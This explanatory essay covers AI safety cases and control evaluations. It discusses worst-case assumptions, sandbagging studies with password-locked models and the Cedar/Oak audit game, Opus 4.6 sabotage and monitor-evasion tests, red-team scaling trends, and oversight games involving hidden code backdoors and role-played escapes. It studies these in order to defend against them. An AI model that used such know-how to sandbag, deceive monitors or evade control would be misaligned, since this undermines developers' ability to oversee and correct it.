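
### Worst cases in published safety cases

Anthropic's 2024 sketches concern models more capable than those it had at the time. The hypothetical developers begin with three abilities that early-warning tests haven't ruled out: sabotaging the organisation that uses the model, behaving differently in tests than in deployment, and undermining oversight that the model takes part in. The safety case must then hold as if the model had these abilities, even though nobody has shown that it does.

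Alongside its worst-case premises, the control sketch includes one that is nearly the best case. The developers assume a negligible chance of sabotage by the weaker models that serve as monitors. They may be right, since they choose those models for being too weak to scheme, but if they are wrong, the monitoring provides much less protection. Anthropic thought that none of its sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

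OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses worst-case reasoning to classify models. It sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model is "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards for Critical models even during development, and it says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

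Measured capability isn't enough to classify a model, because OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI's framework lets evaluators use "a conservative upper bound" on its results. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if it hasn't yet formally decided that the model has crossed it.

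Precautionary classification lets a developer act before the evidence is complete, and it makes clear what the developer has to do next. But treating a model as High is only a worst-case assumption if the developer has ruled out Critical. The framework also takes a less cautious approach to a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, because it requires the safeguards to withstand the ability that OpenAI has "discovered", which leaves out anything the tests missed.

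Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply worst-case reasoning to people instead of models. They consider novices who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer adds this delay to the time an attempt would otherwise take, estimates how many novices would persist, and calculates the expected harm per year. They admit that some of the assumptions behind the calculation are false, but the developer can make all of them conservative. For example, they use an upper bound for the number of requests a novice would benefit from each day.

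Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also describe three ways to run the red team's test. In the most realistic version, the red team does not know the information it is trying to extract and faces a penalty for wrong answers, much as a real novice would lose time by acting on them. A more conservative version removes the penalty and only limits how often the red team can submit answers. In the most conservative version, the red team knows the right answers in advance and can tell immediately when the assistant is wrong. They choose the middle version. The most conservative version has a practical advantage, though, because red teamers who keep repeating the same tasks will learn the answers anyway.

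Their boldest assumption is that all the safeguards suddenly stop working. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, someone releases a method that defeats them, and the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit. The developer has promised to correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise, so it has about two months to notice. The simulation also assumes that the method does not change how often people attempt the harm, though more people might try if it became widely known.

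A control-based safety case could also assume a sudden collapse, but probably not on the same three-month timetable, which is based on how slowly novices work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues leave open how to handle threats that unfold faster, and an AI model attacking from inside a company's systems could well be one.

### Too many worst cases

If a developer sets every unknown to its worst value, no deployment will look acceptable, as the last row of the table shows. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues worry that evaluations this conservative would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies unnecessarily. People might also stop taking the results seriously, even the results that matter.

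A worst-case assumption should describe an attacker that could exist. A model that attacks constantly gets many attempts, while one that waits for perfect openings has a high chance of success on each. Assuming both many attempts and a high success rate makes disaster seem almost certain, but no single model would behave in both ways. The developer should look for the worst single attacker instead of combining the worst features of several.

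When a worst-case estimate fails, it also shows which evidence would help most. In the four-step example, good evidence about access could lower the estimate by a factor of ten, while evidence about human review could only halve it. A developer can then gather the evidence needed to replace an assumption it finds too harsh. For example, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues suggest that a more detailed study of how many requests a novice benefits from each day could justify a lower figure than their upper bound.

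### Attacks nobody has thought of

If the developer takes the red team's most successful attack as its worst case, it has found only the worst known attack.

Worst-case assumptions about outcomes cover more than assumptions about attacks. Setting "evades monitoring" to 100 percent covers every way of evading it, including undiscovered ones, and simulating the collapse of the safeguards has the same advantage. But neither covers a route to harm that the developer left out of the analysis. In the misuse safety case, the claim that only one route matters rests on expert judgement. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues accept that their approach is harder to use where there are many routes. They suggest testing a harm that is especially easy to get help with, because a red team that can't get help with that one probably can't get help with the others.

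### Conservative for one purpose, lax for another

A high upper bound on daily requests is conservative when the developer tests how well it patches weaknesses, because the red team gets more requests through between patches. In the formula for risk, the same high bound is not conservative, because with everything else fixed it makes the safeguards look like a stronger deterrent. Suppose an attempt takes 100 days without safeguards, and getting each request past the safeguards takes an hour. At three requests a day, the safeguards add 300 hours to the attempt, but at one request a day they add only 100. A careful developer would therefore use a high value in the patching test and a low one in the formula.

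Whole safety cases can differ in the same way. The misuse case includes the claim that the assistant is unlikely to fake good behaviour during tests, partly because a misaligned model would have little reason to help novices cause harm. This premise is plausible when the threat comes from users, but a control-based safety case can't reuse it, because there the model itself is the threat. OpenAI's framework accordingly separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model.

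### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers have a more exact method for working with worst cases. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so an assessment has to account for the remaining doubt.

Suppose the developer is 95 percent sure that the proxy's attack success rate is at most 2.6 percent, but has no bound on the rate if that is wrong. In the worst case, the rate is 2.6 percent if the developer is right and 100 percent if it is wrong. The chance that the next attack succeeds is then 0.95 × 2.6 + 5, or about 7.5 percent. A tighter bound could not bring this chance below 5 percent unless the developer also became more confident in the bound.

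Conservative Bayesian inference extends this reasoning to test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference updates a prior with the results. The prior is a full description of how likely the developer considers each possible failure rate before testing. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify one in full detail. In the conservative version, the developer states only the beliefs it can defend, considers every prior that fits them, and uses whichever gives the worst answer.

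For example, a developer might be 90 percent confident, before testing, that the rate is at most 0.1 percent. It wants to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 percent. The worst prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 0.1 percent and the other 10 percent just above 1 percent. After n independent trials without a success, the developer's confidence is

0.9(0.999)^n / [0.9(0.999)^n + 0.1(0.99)^n]

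This reaches 95 percent confidence after 83 trials, whereas the rule of three requires about 300. With only 10 percent confidence at the start, the developer would need 569 trials. A worst-case method can therefore require less testing than a standard one, provided there is good evidence for the initial belief.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a standard analysis requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The paper's method requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent confident.

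The method requires more testing when the initial beliefs are weak. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which an ordinary analysis, with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602 tests without a failure. The conservative version requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which parts of that prior the assessor keeps. With some sets of beliefs, no amount of further testing can support the claim after a single failure.

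Salako and Muhammad respond to the objection that this is too conservative by arguing that the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so an unacceptable result means the evidence was too weak to rule out an unacceptable system. They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Zhao and colleagues show that when an assessor takes the worst prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, and uses it for another, such as confidence in a bound, any resulting error makes the system look safer than it would in the true worst case.

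### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Zhao and colleagues also ask how much testing a new version needs after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 percent, about 170 million. This last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had a strong initial belief about the old version's safety but can judge the new one only by comparison with the old.

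Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version can mean that the new version needs more testing. Unless the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, they must allow for the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is not. An extremely long clean record fits that possibility well.

This makes the worst-case approach hard to use when extrapolating from a proxy. A developer expects a stronger model to be a better attacker, so it can't be confident that the successor's attack success rate will be no higher under the same safeguards. In the self-driving example, if confidence that the new version is no worse falls to 10 percent or less, the worst-case confidence in its safety is zero, however long the test. The developer would have to defend some other belief, such as that the successor's odds of success are at most six times the proxy's,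 and would again have to justify the factor of six.

### Choosing between the two

For each unknown, the developer should first assume the worst value it can't rule out. If the safety case still meets its risk limit, the developer should keep the assumption, since it then doesn't matter how much stronger the successor is in that respect. If the case fails, a numerical margin is appropriate only if measurements show how much the quantity changes from one model to the next. Without such measurements, the developer has to test the successor itself, change the safeguards or restrict the deployment.

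Developers should nearly always assume that the model is hostile and knows the safeguards, because no measurements could support a margin for either. Whether they should also assume that the safeguards fail together depends on the stakes. If one safeguard misses 5 percent of attempts, another misses 10 percent, and monitoring catches half of all attacks in time, the model has at worst a 9.1 percent chance of succeeding before the developer stops it. That is just within the 10 percent limit used earlier for a lesser harm, but about ninety times the 0.1 percent limit for a catastrophe.

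The hardest thing to estimate is how often the successor will beat the better safeguard. The worst case is 100 percent, and no data support a lower figure. At 100 percent, any safety case that relies on that safeguard fails. The developer could instead withhold some access that the harm requires. OpenAI's framework lists this as a possible safeguard, since a model can't cause the harm if it has no channel for doing so. The developer would then have to show that the restriction holds. That is easier than predicting the skill of an untested model, unless the model might be good enough at hacking to remove the restriction.

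## How much do red teams miss, and does the gap grow with each model generation?

An upper confidence bound accounts for the limited number of trials, but not for a red team that fails to elicit the proxy's full capability. Suppose the proxy's attack success rate is 1 percent with the red team's prompts but would be 5 percent with better ones. If the red team sees 3 successes in 300 trials, the upper bound is 2.6 percent, and running ten times as many trials would only bring it closer to 1 percent.

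The elicitation gap is hard to measure because normally nobody knows everything a model can do. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it evaluators can recover. In these experiments, prompting is unreliable, but fine-tuning on the right task usually recovers the full ability. The experiments don't show how the gap changes across generations of real models, but there are good reasons to expect it to grow if evaluators keep using the same methods.

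### Why evaluators get less than the model can do

Refusals are the easiest cause to fix. A model trained to decline harmful requests may also decline the red team's requests, and the evaluators then record a failed attack that the model could have carried out. Developers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's tests) describes three weapons-related tests on which later training snapshots scored poorly because they often refused. The helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly.

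Poor prompts and tools also make a model perform below its ability, and this effect could shrink or grow as models become more capable. A stronger model needs less help to understand what the red team wants, but it can also do more with good tools, so it loses more without them.

Outside testers often have little time. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment because it expected useful experiments to take too long to develop. Both were looking at how the model is inclined to behave, but a red team in a control evaluation can also run out of time. Stronger models can carry out longer attacks, which take longer to run and check, so the part of the gap caused by limited time should grow unless developers allow more time.

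Evaluators who skip fine-tuning miss any capabilities that prompting doesn't elicit. Fine-tuning usually requires examples of good performance, and these get harder to find as models improve. Evaluators can fine-tune a weak model on examples from a stronger one, but for its best model, a developer has no stronger model to take examples from. People may not be able to write better attacks than that model could devise itself.

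Deliberate underperformance should grow most clearly with capability, because a model can hardly underperform on purpose in tests it doesn't recognise. When the UK institute prompted models to judge single conversations, Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who relied on such remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily sandbag, though, and the institute found no sabotage of research in its tests.

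### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced a way to test elicitation on models whose hidden capability is known. Researchers fine-tune a model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and like a much weaker one otherwise. Most of the training examples with weak answers include a wrong password, so the model learns to respond only to the right one. Evaluators then try to restore the strong performance without the password. Afterwards, the researchers supply the password to see how much of that performance the evaluators missed.

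Krasheninnikov (2024), in slides with the same title, reports that a few examples were enough to unlock these models with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also used password-locked models. According to Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025), it confirmed that a few examples are enough and had some success with anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests.

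Taylor and colleagues could not repeat that second result. Their anti-refusal training nearly eliminated refusals, but performance on most tasks got worse. They point out that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the tests, which may explain the difference.

The UK institute ran an experiment with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic in which two teams competed. One team prepared five models, and the other played the evaluators and had to work out which models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities. Cedar hid its abilities on many kinds of task, and Oak hid them only on hacking challenges. The other three hid nothing, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

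At first, the evaluators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the other two.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that they changed their minds about it. They still classified only two models correctly, partly because they became less suspicious of Oak. They had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, the only tests where it was holding back.

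When Taylor and colleagues did that training after the contest, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. We can compare this with the hidden ability by calculating a recovery rate:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

The password raised Oak's score by 13 points. A prompt that raised it by 8 points therefore recovered about 62 percent of the hidden ability, while fine-tuning recovered about 270 percent. Either the password didn't unlock everything or, more likely, fine-tuning also taught Oak something new. Harmless models improved too, including one that gained 10 points on a science test after training on a single example.

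This makes fine-tuning a poor way to prove that a model was sandbagging. But evaluators don't need that proof to estimate how dangerous a model could be, and in a control evaluation it is safe for that estimate to be somewhat too high. Taylor and colleagues likewise suggest that developers may do better to focus on removing underperformance than on detecting it.

However, training a model on one task doesn't always improve it at another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other subjects did not change its hacking score. So a red team that fine-tunes its proxy on one kind of attack can't assume it has also brought out the proxy's ability at others.

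Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms strategically, which could do well whenever it recognises training and underperform elsewhere. But the contest may also have made detection look harder than it is. The first team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models never had to reason about it in writing, where evaluators might have noticed it. Both sandbagging models were built on the same Llama model, and the contest had only one team of evaluators and a few models, so one out of five can't serve as a general detection rate.

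### The gap in larger models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how the gap due to refusals changes with model size. They tested the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They estimated each model's usable dangerous ability as

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

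where accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge, and compliance is the share of harmful requests the model agrees to answer. They then removed the safeguards, in one version by fine-tuning on just 51 examples, and measured again.

In the Llama family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55 percent in the smallest model to about 85 percent in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of harmful requests, but without safeguards compliance reached as much as 95 percent. If we assume 5 and 95 percent for every size, and multiply accuracy by compliance to get effective capability, removing the safeguards raises the smallest model's from 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions is therefore about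 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

With the safeguards on, effective capability stayed roughly constant as the models grew. An evaluator who tested only the safeguarded versions would have seen no increase in danger, although the larger models contained much more knowledge. A control red team that let its proxy refuse would likewise miss more of the proxy's ability as the proxy improved.

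This evidence concerns only one cause of the gap, and a developer can remove most of that cause's effect by testing a helpful-only version of the model. The comparison is also between model sizes within a family rather than successive generations. Dombrowski and colleagues add that two families are too few to establish a general pattern, that the models had fairly simple safeguards, and that the product of accuracy and compliance is only a stand-in for real danger. For example, a model might answer harmless test questions well but give poor answers to harmful ones.

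Developers could calculate this gap for their own models by testing them with and without safeguards. They rarely do both, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), which reviews leading companies' safety disclosures.

### Cheap and strong red teams

It is impractical for a developer to run a full red team on every version of a model, so it would help if a quick test gave the same result. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared quick and compute-intensive attacks on 33 small open models. The strong red team combined six automated methods and tried 727 different prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, counting an attack as a success if any prompt worked. The quickest test made the harmful request once. It took about a second, compared with 29 minutes of computing on a high-end chip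 for the full set.

The low-resource test ranked models in nearly the same order as the strong red team, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across model families (1 would mean identical order). But it greatly underestimated how often attacks could succeed. Its attacks generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, except against models that the strong red team beat almost every time. No simple factor converted one success rate into the other.

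A low-budget red team could therefore help a developer choose which version of its safeguards to test thoroughly, but it couldn't provide the attack success rate for a safety case. Even to rank the versions, the low-budget test needed at least 50 requests, because with fewer it often produced no successful attacks. Beyer and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger models or other attacks.

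The ranking might hold up less well in a control evaluation, where the model is the attacker, because a more capable model may gain more from a strong red team's prompts and tools. Two proxies that look equally dangerous in a quick test could then perform very differently in a thorough one.

### The under-elicited test of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic encountered the elicitation problem with a test called Subversion Strategy, which measures whether a model can take a harmful action rarely enough to avoid detection before release but still succeed in deployment. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 "clearly under-elicited" on this test, enough to undermine confidence in the results, and had no other test of this ability ready.

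In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi favors proceeding as if future models had the ability. This is sensible because we have no usable measurement to apply a safety margin to.

Anthropic had more success with SHADE-Arena, a test in which the model tries to complete a harmful side task while a weaker model monitors it. Opus 4.6 succeeded without being caught in 18 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its extended reasoning, and in 16 percent when it had no extended reasoning. When it could plan in a hidden scratchpad, it succeeded in 46 percent, which Anthropic treats as an approximate upper bound on what the model could do with the best elicitation.

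Going from 18 to 46 percent multiplies the odds of success by about 3.9, which gives some idea of how large an elicitation gap could be. But the hidden scratchpad also gives the monitor less information, so part of the increase reflects a weaker defence. The comparison also can't establish that 46 percent is an upper bound, because another method, such as training the model specifically for sabotage, might work better.

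Opus 4.6's score of 16 percent is odd because the older Opus 4.5 scored 26 percent under the same conditions. Anthropic says this was "almost certainly not due to sandbagging", since Opus 4.6 scored well in other settings. Thezvi finds the drop suspicious. Anthropic is probably right that the model wasn't sandbagging, because a model that wanted to appear harmless would have had little reason to succeed 46 percent of the time with the scratchpad. The prompts may have suited the older model better, in which case the test still underestimates the new one.

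To look for sandbagging more directly, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and researchers reviewed the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also looked for tasks where scores fell during training, which might mean that the model had learned to hide an ability. Scores fell on eight of about 200 tasks, and Anthropic could not fully explain two of the drops. It accepts that this kind of check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions.

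Thezvi suggests checking whether a model's results on dangerous tasks are consistent with its results on related harmless ones. This takes little effort and would expose a model that underperforms only on the dangerous ones. It would be much less useful against a model like Cedar, which also held back on ordinary tasks.

### Testing a version trained to attack

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers should train versions of a model to be as good as possible at each dangerous task and test those, because otherwise they underestimate what the model could be made to do. According to the post, only OpenAI has committed to this, and there is limited evidence that it follows through. One commenter, whose team helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalls thinking then that the tests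 would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning. Almost three years later, he was surprised that fine-tuning was still not the norm.

The argument is even stronger for control evaluations, because evaluators can't count on the model's cooperation. The results with Cedar and Oak also suggest that training on the actual task is the most reliable way to overcome underperformance.

For a control evaluation, the developer would train the proxy to attack the safeguards under test. This training doesn't always need examples of successful attacks, because the test environment can record whether the harm occurred and whether monitoring caught it, and reinforcement learning can use those outcomes as rewards. But a model could defeat this method by never attempting its best attacks, since training can't reinforce attacks the model never tries. Starting with a few demonstrations of successful attacks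 might help by giving the model examples to imitate and improve on.

An older proxy has one advantage over the developer's newest model because a stronger model can supply the demonstrations, which lets the red team bring out more of what the proxy can do. The developer can then measure the older proxy better, but that proxy is further from the model the developer wants to deploy.

Special training is expensive, and it creates a model practised at defeating the developer's own safeguards, which makes it more important to contain the model and protect it from theft. It also doesn't permanently settle how capable the model can be. As another commenter on the post points out, people keep building better tools around a model after its release, so its most capable version doesn't exist yet when it is released.

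### Measuring the gap by generation

Since methods of elicitation improve, a developer can find out how much its red team missed by testing the same model again later. It could keep a record in this way:

1. When the red team first tests a model, write down the attack success rate, the number of trials, and the time, tools and training the red team used.
2. Store the model, the safeguards and the test scenarios without changing them.
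3. After a fixed interval, such as a year, have a red team attack the same model behind the same safeguards with the best methods then available.
4. Divide the odds of success in the second test by the odds in the first.
5. Plot this factor for each generation, together with its uncertainty.

The safeguards have to stay the same because better ones could offset better attacks. The interval has to be fixed because red teams would otherwise have had more time to improve their attacks on the oldest models, which would make the gap seem to shrink over time. Odds make it easier to compare generations that start from different success rates.

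The table shows what such a record might look like. All the figures are invented.

| Generation | First test | Re-test after a year | Factor by which odds rose | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 300 (1%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | 2.0 | 0.5 to 8.2 |
| 2 | 6 of 300 (2%) | 18 of 300 (6%) | 3.1 | 1.2 to 8.0 |
| 3 | 9 of 300 (3%) | 36 of 300 (12%) | 4.4 | 2.1 to 9.3 |

The factor more than doubles over three generations, but the intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance. There may have been no gap in the first generation. With 3,000 independent trials in each test and the same success rates, the interval would be 1.3 to 3.1 for the first generation and 3.5 to 5.6 for the third, which would be good evidence that the gap is growing.

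Suppose the developer now tests a fourth generation and gets an upper bound of 2.6 percent. It can't re-test this model for another year, so it uses the third generation's factor of 4.4, which raises the bound to 10.5 percent. Using 9.3, the upper end of the interval, would raise it to 20 percent. Both exceed the 5.6 percent allowed in the earlier example with a 10 percent risk limit, so the deployment would fail on the elicitation gap alone, before the developer makes any allowance for a successor that is better at attacking.

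Reusing the last factor is also optimistic if the gap is growing. If attack success depends on the difference in capability between the attacker and the defences, a red team whose methods stay the same may fall further behind with each generation.

None of the studies described here provides such a series. Dombrowski and colleagues compared models of different sizes, and Taylor and colleagues measured hidden abilities they had created themselves. Anthropic comes closest in one respect, because it updated the attacker's prompts for SHADE-Arena between its reports on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Running Opus 4.5 with both the old and new prompts against the same monitor would give one row of the table.

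### When the measured gap shrinks

A smaller rise between tests doesn't necessarily mean that the first red team did better, because the later test may also have missed the best attack. Suppose the fourth generation has a success rate of 3 percent in its first test and 5 percent a year later. The odds have risen by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 4.4 for the previous generation. But if the best possible attack would succeed 40 percent of the time, the first test understated the odds by a factor of about 22.

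The re-test measures only the difference between two red teams. If neither team fine-tunes the model, both results miss anything that only fine-tuning would reveal. If the model recognises both tests and holds back, the two results may agree closely and both be far too low. The measured factor is therefore closer to a minimum for the real gap than to an estimate of it, and it will fall furthest short when the model is much more capable than everyone testing it.

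Repeating the re-test can help show whether red teams have reached the model's limit. If the success rate rises again in the second and third years, the earlier teams had not reached it. If the rate stops rising, they may have reached it, or they may all have run into the same obstacle.

As a better check, the developer could give the red team a password-locked copy of the model at each re-test and measure how much of the hidden ability the team recovers, since the developer already knows the copy's full ability. If red teams recovered 90 percent of it in the second generation but only 40 percent in the fourth, the developer should treat a smaller measured gap in the fourth as a sign of weaker red teaming. A high recovery rate in both generations would make it more believable that the gap had really shrunk, but would not prove it, because a model that is hiding something for its own reasons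 may be harder to unlock than one with a password.

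## Do trends measured on weaker models predict stronger ones?

A developer with several weaker models can run the same control evaluation on each, plot attack success rate against capability, and extend the trend to the target model. A reliable trend would let the developer estimate the factor for a stronger successor, which was invented in the earlier calculations. Trends have worked for small steps between similar models. But several recent forecasts of how well models would hack were too low, and a trend can't account for an attack that none of the weaker models could try.

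### What a fitted trend needs

The developer first needs a capability axis, a scale that ranks models by general ability. Each model's score has to come from tests other than the control evaluation, because the developer must place the target model on the axis before anyone tests it against the safeguards.

Extrapolating attack success rates to stronger models requires a curve, because a straight line fitted to the rates will eventually exceed 100 percent. A common solution is to fit a straight line to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This line becomes an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent when converted back into rates.

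The results have to come from several model generations tested with the same safeguards, the same scenarios and equally good elicitation. If the gap between what models can do and what testers elicit grows, the measured trend will be too flat. Better safeguards can also hide an increase in the attacker's ability. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the time red teamers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations. Attack success rates measured across such a change would mostly reflect the improvement in the safeguards.

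The developer should run a hold-out test of the trend by fitting it to the older model generations, forecasting the newest generation's result, and comparing the forecast with the measured result. Many curves pass close to four points, so a close fit to the points used to draw the curve is weak evidence that it will predict the next one. The developer should also choose the curve before seeing the held-out result.

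### Extending four points

Suppose a developer runs 300 trials on each of four model generations, evenly spaced in capability, and attacks succeed 3, 5, 12 and 18 times. A straight line in log-odds fits these results closely, and the odds of success rise by a factor of 1.9 per generation.

| Generation | Measured | Forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | | |
| 2 | 1.7% | | |
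| 3 | 4.0% | | |
| 4 | 6.0% | | |
| 5 | | 11.5% | 4.8% to 25.0% |
| 6 | | 19.8% | 7.2% to 43.8% |

In log-odds, the interval extends on each side of the forecast by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where n is the number of points, s is their typical scatter around the line, x − x̄ is the distance from the middle of the data, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the measured points from that middle. The square root is 1.58 for the fifth generation and 1.92 for the sixth, so distance matters, but t matters more. Fitting a line uses up two of the four points, which leaves very little to estimate the scatter from. The multiplier t is therefore 4.3, compared with about 2 in a large sample.

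The points in the example also happen to fall unusually close to the line. They scatter around it by only 0.14, while sampling error with so few successes would usually produce about 0.4. With a scatter of 0.4, the interval for the fifth generation would run from about 1 to 66 percent. More trials would reduce the sampling error, but not the scatter due to real differences between models.

The interval also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the rates themselves fits the four points about as well and predicts 7.5 percent for the fifth generation and 9.2 percent for the sixth. In the earlier example, the attack success rate could be at most 5.6 percent to meet the 10 percent risk limit. The curve and the line both give forecasts above 5.6 percent for the fifth generation, but the interval includes 5.6 percent, so this trend doesn't show whether the successor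 would meet the limit.

### Attack success and the difference in capability

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) fitted curves of this kind to more than 600 pairs of language models, in which one model tried to get the other to comply with harmful requests. Unlike in a control evaluation, the only safeguard was the attacked model's own refusals, but the results still show how attack success varies with capability across many models.

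The attackers were 22 open models, fine-tuned so that they would not refuse to take part. The 29 target models included closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker used up to four automated methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The analysis includes only the most successful method for each pair of attacker and target.

Their capability axis was the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores a and the attacked model scores d, the capability gap is

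gap = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(d/(1 − d))

They fitted a separate line for most of the attacked models, and the median line was

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the attacking and target models have the same score, the attack succeeds for about 31 percent of requests. When the attacker scores 60 percent and the target scores 80 percent, it succeeds for about 8 percent. Against the same target, an attacker that scores 60 percent has twice the odds of success of one that scores 50 percent.

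Developers want a factor like that doubling, but this one describes one model persuading another. A model that attacks monitoring and access restrictions might gain much more or much less from the same ten-point increase. Panfilov and colleagues found that success correlated best with the social-science parts of the test, perhaps because persuasion requires understanding people. For an attack that is mostly hacking, a different test would probably predict success better.

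In the study's hold-out test, a curve fitted to attacks on the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for newer closed models left out of the fit. This is encouraging, but Panfilov and colleagues had curves for several families and reported that this one generalised best. The curve for the better-protected Llama 3 family lay further to the right, meaning attackers needed a larger advantage for the same success. A forecaster who had to pick a family in advance could have picked one whose curve predicted the newer models less well.

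Four early Llama models, which the median line excludes, resisted attack far better than their capability scores would predict, possibly because of heavy safety training. A new attack method can instead make models easier to attack than predicted, since the stronger methods in the study shifted the curve and made it steeper. Capability therefore predicts attack success well only while training and attack methods stay roughly the same.

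Panfilov and colleagues also forecast how often human red teamers would succeed, assuming that these humans score 89.8 percent. Their formula predicts success on about 11 percent of requests against a model scoring 95 percent, and on under 1 percent against one scoring 99 percent. A developer that tracked only its human red team would see attack success fall with each model generation, even if a stronger AI attacker could still succeed.

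### Oversight games

The Panfilov study varies both the attacking model and the model resisting the attack. In a control evaluation, the outcome often depends on whether a weaker monitor notices what a stronger model is doing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this with four games between an overseer and an adversary, both language models.

They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability

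1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. Every model got one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against the model's general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

The curve they propose has three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game properly and its rating is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until further ability no longer helps, then flattens again. They saw all three parts in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the four oversight games, they used the fitted lines to project how often oversight would succeed if the adversary's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

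| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Projected oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an escape in a role-played story | Overseers improve, adversaries hardly change | 9.4% |

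The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The projections also include a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model, where that helps. Success falls further as the gap in ability widens between the overseer and the model it oversees.

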